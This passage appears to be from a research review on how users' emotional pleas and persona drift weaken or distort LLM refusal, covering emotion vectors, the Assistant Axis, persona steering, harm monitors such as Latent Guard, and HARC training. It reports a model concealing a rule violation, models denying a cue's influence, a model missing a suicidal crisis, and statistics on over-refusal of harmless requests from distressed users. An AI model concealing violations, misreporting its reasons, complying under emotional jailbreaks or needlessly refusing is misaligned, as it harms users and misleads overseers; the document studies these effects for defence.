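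Both readings are flexible enough to explain most of the published results. Peiris therefore proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes that Anthropic had analysed with other tools, in which Claude concealed a rule violation. If the emotion vectors stayed flat while features for concealment were active, something the emotion vectors don't capture would explain Claude's behaviour in those episodes.

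Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, raises a different objection, based on research on human emotion. Human emotions interpret a situation and then reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. Gross finds partial support for the interpretive function in Claude but mixed evidence for the reorganising one, because the vectors change the output without that wider reorganisation.

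Whether these vectors represent emotions or situations matters for refusal. In the Tylenol test, the "afraid" vector's activation rose with the dose, so it could measure danger. If an emotional message changed refusal through such a vector, the mechanism might be a change in harm recognition rather than a separate effect of emotion.

### Emotional conversations and the assistant persona

Emotion could also act through the character the model is playing. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the model's default answers. The result is the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model is behaving much like its usual assistant character.

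They then had another AI model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Emotional disclosures were among the kinds of message most likely to precede a low projection.

The latest message mattered most for drift. A numerical summary of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, so a single emotional message might be enough to cause drift. However, practical questions kept models near the assistant end, and most requests that a model might refuse are practical questions. If such a request includes an emotional plea, the plea could move the model away from the assistant end while the question keeps it there.

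Lu and colleagues measured the projection over the words of the model's answers. Comforting answers differ in style from technical ones, so some of the drift may come from a change in what the model was writing about rather than a change in its persona.

In some conversations, the drift came with serious failures. As a simulated user became more distressed and attached to it, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged the user's withdrawal from other people and missed signs of a suicidal crisis. The researchers replayed the conversation while keeping the projection from falling below a minimum $\tau$:

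$$h' = h + \max(\tau - \hat{a}\cdot h,\ 0)\,\hat{a}$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\hat{a}$ is the axis, scaled to length one. With this cap, the model recognised the user's distress and suggested that they also talk to other people. This is good evidence that the axis affects how a model treats a vulnerable user, but it doesn't show that the same user could get a harmful request answered.

### Does leaving the assistant persona weaken refusal?

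To link drift to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance along the axis explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since the "demon" role gave more harmful answers than the "angel" role although both were about equally far from the assistant. A model that has drifted towards a gentle confidant might be more like the angel.

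Steering models back towards the assistant end of the axis made persona-based jailbreaks much less successful. The models mostly still answered but redirected the topic to something harmless, and refusals rose only slightly in some of them. The axis therefore seems to affect the content of an answer more than whether the model refuses.

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) measured the cosine between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis. It was −0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.06 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Moving away from the assistant would therefore have little direct effect on the refusal signal, and if anything would raise it slightly.

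Zhong and Li then steered both models towards a compliant persona. In Llama, refusal of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although 56.2% of the answers were degenerate and only 42.2% got around the refusal. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusal back to 96.8%. They conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but that the persona blocks its expression in late layers. In the terms used here, that would be a downstream change.

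The design doesn't support this conclusion well. The researchers added the persona vector at layer 20, so removing it at layer 20 undid the intervention. Removing it at layer 18 did nothing because the vector hadn't been added yet, and removing it at layer 24 worked less well because several layers had already used it. This pattern would appear regardless of where the mechanism was.

The persona vector may also have lowered the refusal signal directly. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which Zhong and Li consider too weak for the two to cancel. But they scaled the persona vector to three times the length of a reference vector, so adding it lowered the refusal signal by about 0.54 of the reference length in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen. They don't report how strong the signal was to begin with, so we can't tell whether this was enough to prevent refusal.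 They also found directions for "nurturing" and "supportive" personas, which are closer to what an emotional user might bring out, but they tested refusal only with the compliant persona.

The persona direction had very little effect on OLMo 3's decisions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that ablating it changed the decision on one of 100 requests. Ablating random directions changed none, and ablating a direction linked to moral judgement changed 12.

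### The link that nobody has measured

None of these studies measured both emotion vectors and the effect of a user's distress on the refusal signal. Miao and colleagues measured how distress moves the refusal signal, but not emotion vectors. Anthropic measured emotion vectors and conduct, but not how a refusal direction moves when a user is upset. The valence and arousal steering study and *FreakOut-LLM*, which includes questionnaire scores, don't report what happened to the refusal signal.

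Llama 3.1 8B is the obvious model for connecting these measurements. Researchers could take matched calm and distressed prompts, cancel the change that distress makes along the emotion vectors, and check whether the refusal signal returns to its value on the calm prompts.

The model's emotion representations could not drive the change if they formed after the refusal decision. Reblitz-Richardson's experiments suggest that this decision is mostly made by layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B. If a representation of pleasantness emerged as late in Llama as it does in Apertus, which also has 32 layers, it would be too late to influence refusal. It may well emerge earlier, since a probe could already detect the user's emotion at layer 11 in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. But that probe detected the emotion the user had expressed, and a representation that affects the model's own behavior could form later.

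## What would each mechanism imply for safety and for the model's character?

Each mechanism would call for a different safeguard. If emotional framing only suppresses refusal, a monitor that reads the harmfulness signal should still flag the request, and training could make refusal follow harm recognition more closely. If framing changes harm recognition, both measures lose the signal they depend on, and the model needs better judgement of context. If framing acts after the refusal signal, that signal can look normal even when the model complies, so developers have to check the answer itself. Of the three, a change in harm recognition looks most like a response to reasons, but a drop in one signal can't show that the model has reasoned.

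The table shows what to expect from each safeguard when a plea or story gets a harmful request answered.

| Safeguard | Refusal suppression | Changed harm recognition | Downstream change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the harmfulness signal | Flags the request | May miss it | Flags the request |
| Monitoring the refusal signal | Detects the fall | Detects the fall | Finds nothing unusual |
| Training both signals to rise together | Should help | Has little harm signal to build on | Has little to correct in the prompt |
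| Checking the answer | Should work | Should work if the checker recognises the harm | Should work |

### A monitor that reads harm recognition

Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from a model's harmfulness clusters, is a monitor of the first type in the table. If Latent Guard classifies a request as harmful, the system can cut off the answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that it performed about as well as Llama Guard 3, or better, across several kinds of attack, and did especially well on persuasion prompts. It should also keep working if someone retrains the model to accept harmful requests, because such retraining left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

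Emotional requests would be a hard test for Latent Guard, which reads only the last token of the user's instruction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that harm readings depend heavily on which token is used, so a plea at the end of a request could shift the reading without changing the model's assessment of how harmful the request is. A single harmfulness direction may also not be enough. A forum post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, reports that the directions for different categories of harm are related but don't converge on one.

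False alarms are another concern. *False Sense of Security* (Wang et al.) reports that probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest requests with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. Latent Guard uses a different method and reportedly does well on harmless requests that models refuse, so its false-alarm rate may be much lower. But even a low rate matters when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 distressed messages are harmful, and that a monitor catches 75% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would catch 75 harmful messages and flag 1,998 harmless ones. Cutting off every flagged answer would then mostly affect people who had done nothing wrong, so a flag should lead to a closer check instead.

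### Training refusal to follow harm recognition

After finding attacks that separated the two signals, Chua and colleagues developed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which trains them to rise together on harmful requests. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation after the instruction and the refusal direction. The training penalties are

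$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $m$ is the level that both cosines should reach on harmful requests. If $m$ is 0.5 and a harmful request has cosines of 0.6 and 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the second cosine, the refusal signal. HARC applies the same penalties to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer. It also trains the model on example refusals and keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

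The table gives results in percent. The average covers four attacks, including persuasion.

| | Llama 3.1 8B: before | Llama 3.1 8B: after | Qwen 2.5 7B: before | Qwen 2.5 7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average | 43.0 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 13.3 |
| Attack success, rewording | 47.0 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 14.0 |
| Attack success, computer code | 35.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
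| Over-refusal, CoCoNot | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Capability, average of five tests | 66.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 71.7 |

With HARC, attacks succeeded 4.67 times less often on Llama and 4.75 times less often on Qwen, with almost no change in capability. Its low rate of refusing harmless requests is more impressive. Preference training (DPO), which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, cut average attack success on Llama even further, to 6.7%, but the model then refused 48.8% of XSTest's harmless requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data as HARC also increased these refusals, to 23.9%. But ordinary fine-tuning lacked a term to preserve answers to harmless requests, so that term may explain some of the benefit that Chua and colleagues attribute to the coupling.

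The penalties also don't make refusal depend on harm recognition. They add two separate terms, so training could raise refusal on harmful requests without connecting the two. The harmfulness and refusal directions did become much more aligned in the trained layers, which is some evidence of a connection. But a close connection would make Latent Guard less useful as a backup monitor. Chua and colleagues want any attack that suppresses one signal to have to suppress the other, and an attack that did so would also get past Latent Guard.

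HARC has other limits. Someone with access to the model's weights can undo it with about 160 harmful training examples, and Chua and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat HARC. They also didn't test harmless requests from distressed users. HARC's training lowers both signals on harmless requests, which might help those users, but only if the model represents their requests as harmless.

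### When the model misjudges the request

If a story about a dying relative lowers the harmfulness signal for a request that is still dangerous, Latent Guard may let the request through, and HARC has little to amplify. This would explain why HARC helped least against attacks hidden in computer code, which barely activate the harmfulness or refusal signal. HARC helped much more against rewording. That attack also lowers the harmfulness signal, but it leaves the refusal signal active, and the model recognizes the harm again while answering, a stage that HARC's training also covers. Chua and colleagues consider the problem unsolved when a model recognizes neither the request nor its own answer as harmful.

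Rewriting requests in neutral language before the model judges them, as Panda and Rai did, removes the emotion but can make the model less safe. Miao and colleagues tested this with distressed users by having each model restate the request neutrally and then answer its own restatement. Qwen3 8B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 22.92% to 3.64%, but its harmful compliance rose from 0.52% to 7.81%. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmless requests fell from 21.35% to 12.50% and harmful compliance stayed at zero, partly because the model refused to restate 101 of the 128 harmful requests. Neutral rewriting can also remove facts that make a request more likely to be honest, such as the dog in a request about opening a locked car.

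The better remedy is to train models to distinguish stories that change the likely harm from stories that only make the user more sympathetic. Developers could train on pairs of requests that have the same emotional tone but differ in one fact that affects the likely harm. A model that treats both versions alike either complies too readily with emotional requests or refuses them too readily.

### Watching the answer as the model writes it

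If emotional framing acts downstream, Latent Guard still flags the request, because the harmfulness signal hasn't changed. But that flag doesn't show whether the model will comply, and a monitor of the refusal signal would wrongly predict a refusal. The developer has to check the model's answer as it is generated, or train the model to stop partway through a harmful one. HARC's answer-only version succeeded, which suggests that such training is possible.

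The user's plea can't influence a separate checker that sees only the answer. But without the request, the checker may lack the context to tell a harmful answer from a legitimate one.

Checking the first word won't work for models that reason before answering. *First Token Matters* (2026) traced how the rankings of possible first tokens changed through such a model's layers. In the late layers, agreeable words such as "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top whether or not the final answer was harmful. These words mainly serve to start the reasoning. Developers have to monitor these models' reasoning and final answers.

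### The cost to distressed people

Stricter safeguards could lead models to refuse even more harmless requests from distressed people, who already get fewer answers. EmoRSS, the amplified reversal that Miao and colleagues propose as a remedy, cut refusals of harmless requests from 21.35% in Llama and 22.92% in Qwen to 7.29% in both. Harmful compliance stayed at 0% in Llama and rose to 2.08% in Qwen, an increase of three harmful answers out of 128.

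Those rates come from the phrase-matching rule. When the researchers instead sorted answers by type, the number that left the question unanswered fell from 30 to 16 of 128 in Llama and from 18 to 9 in Qwen, so EmoRSS cut these failures by about half, not two-thirds. It also made some answers blunter. Of the answers that originally included sympathy, 9 of 30 in Llama and 18 of 61 in Qwen became direct answers that didn't acknowledge the user's distress. That is a loss, though most people with a practical question would probably accept it in exchange for an answer.

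General ability, as measured by the MMLU knowledge exam, rose from 58.4% to 60.3% in Llama but fell from 65.0% to 61.5% in Qwen. Simpler remedies had larger drawbacks. Prompting the models to avoid needless refusals reduced them to 15.10% in Llama but raised them to 41.15% in Qwen. Suppressing refusing words during generation achieved the lowest refusal rates, but Llama then answered 31.77% of harmful requests and Qwen answered 18.23%.

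Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what share of distressed users make harmful requests. If the share were 1% and Qwen's results carried over to 10,000 of these users' requests, EmoRSS would produce about 700 more useful answers and two more harmful ones. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because many of the harmless test requests were chosen to sound dangerous and a model would refuse fewer ordinary requests. One harmful answer can also matter more than many unnecessary refusals.

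A harmfulness monitor could improve the trade-off. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses still tend to register as harmless, so a system could reverse the shift for those requests and leave it in place for harmful ones. This would work only if distress doesn't also distort the harmfulness signal.

### Responding to reasons or matching patterns?

A model responds to reasons if its decision changes when a relevant fact changes, but not when only irrelevant wording changes. Changed harm recognition seems to fit this best. The dog in the hot car makes theft less likely, which lowers the harmfulness signal and, in turn, the refusal signal. The fact that justifies the new decision also causes it. Such a model would be open to persuasion, including by a well-told lie. Refusal suppression looks more like giving in, because the model still represents the request as harmful and complies anyway.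 Downstream change is the least informative about the model's judgement, since emotion may only have made the model more likely to open its response sympathetically.

This ranking is unreliable because a direction shows the result of a computation but not the steps that led to it. When researchers read the harmfulness signal, earlier layers have already combined information from the whole prompt. A low reading might come from comparing the user's likely motives or from a learned association between dogs, heat and emergencies. A fall in only the refusal signal is just as ambiguous, since it may reflect a defensible decision that helping matters more.

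Changing the relevant fact would help separate these possibilities. Suppose the harmfulness signal falls from 8 to 3 when the user mentions a dog trapped in the car. A second version of the story could keep the heat and the user's panic but have the dog safe at home and the car empty. If the signal returns to about 8, the model is using the fact that the dog is trapped. If the signal stays near 3, the model is probably responding to the mention of a dog, the heat or the panic.

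There is good evidence that simple associations can look like harm recognition. Wang and colleagues compared their probes with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On data like its training data, this classifier was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%, which was not far below the probes. A classifier can therefore separate harmful from harmless requests in those datasets almost perfectly without any grasp of harm. But a probe learns whatever separates its examples most easily, and the model's refusals may depend on something better.

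The effect of distress on harmless requests also looks more like association. Many XSTest requests are harmless but contain an alarming word, and a user's anxiety is no reason to refuse them. Yet distress raised Qwen's refusals there from 1 of 32 to 9 of 32. Some of the answers counted as refusals may have been useful ones that opened with "I'm sorry", but Miao and colleagues also report a clear refusal in a similar case. Asked for a story about a character who uses heroin, Qwen wrote it for a calm user but refused an anxious one and advised them to seek support. Caution is easier to defend in that case, because an anxious person asking about heroin may be at risk. A model that responds to reasons would therefore be more cautious with that request than with one about a computer process.

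### Models that reason in text

When a model reasons in text before answering, researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the decision changes. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, they generated five pieces of reasoning and five answers from each piece. Answers from the same piece of reasoning varied much less than answers from different pieces, so the decision wasn't fully fixed before the reasoning began.

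Yamaguchi and colleagues then studied 32 requests for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the decision developed gradually. In a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the decision. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that such imitation may have "the form of deliberation without its full function". The two models also differ in size, so imitation may not fully explain the contrast. These experiments didn't involve emotional framing, but in the Llama model, a plea could change the decision by changing only the first sentence of the reasoning.

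Reasoning can also end in an answer that doesn't follow from it. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it throughout several models' reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the refusal score stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, then fell sharply. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, brought attack success below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made refusal more common, so longer deliberation didn't make these models' decisions safer.

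The fall in the probe's score resembles refusal suppression, but the probe may not measure refusal alone. Yin and colleagues trained it on refused harmful requests and answered ordinary ones, so a high score could mean only that the topic is harmful. Either way, a monitor that read only the end of the reasoning would miss the earlier warning.

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models from five families to choose between two options, such as which group of people to save. They added a short cue in favour of one option, then the same cue in favour of the other. One emotional cue said that a particular choice would make the user happy, which is no reason to save one group over another. Emotional appeals and stated preferences had less influence when the models reasoned in text. But reasoning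 made the models much more inclined to continue the pattern when they were shown examples of earlier choices that each favoured the smaller group.

Two other studies partly support a protective effect. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models resisted persuasion from other AI agents more strongly with reasoning switched on. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) gave o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 decisions governed by explicit rules, with and without emotional stories, and found no shift in their decisions in any of nine scenarios. But clear rules make it easier to ignore a story, and requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless rarely come with a rule that settles them.

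Emotion can also change decisions without adding any reason to change them. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered small models along emotion directions while the models made strategic choices, such as whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. The models' choices shifted even though the game stayed the same, and the shifts were often unstable and unlike those expected of people.

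Ordinary pressure can also work when the user gives no reasons. In the conversations Yang and colleagues studied, fallacious arguments lowered endorsement by 3.6 points compared with plain repetition, about as much as emotion did. Of the endorsements that lasted to the end, 84% first appeared after a single push. When the question has a correct answer, giving in to repetition looks like deference, because the user has offered no new evidence.

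Asking the model why it changed its answer may not help. Blandfort and colleagues looked at cases where a cue significantly shifted a model's choices in the opposite direction to the one intended. In 78% of those trials, the model identified the cue but denied that it made any difference. Some of these denials may have been true. If a cue raises the rate of a choice from 50% to 70%, up to 50 of every 70 such choices might have happened anyway, and a single trial can't show which ones the cue caused. A model's explanation of one decision is therefore weak evidence about whether emotion affected that decision, even when the effect across many decisions is clear.
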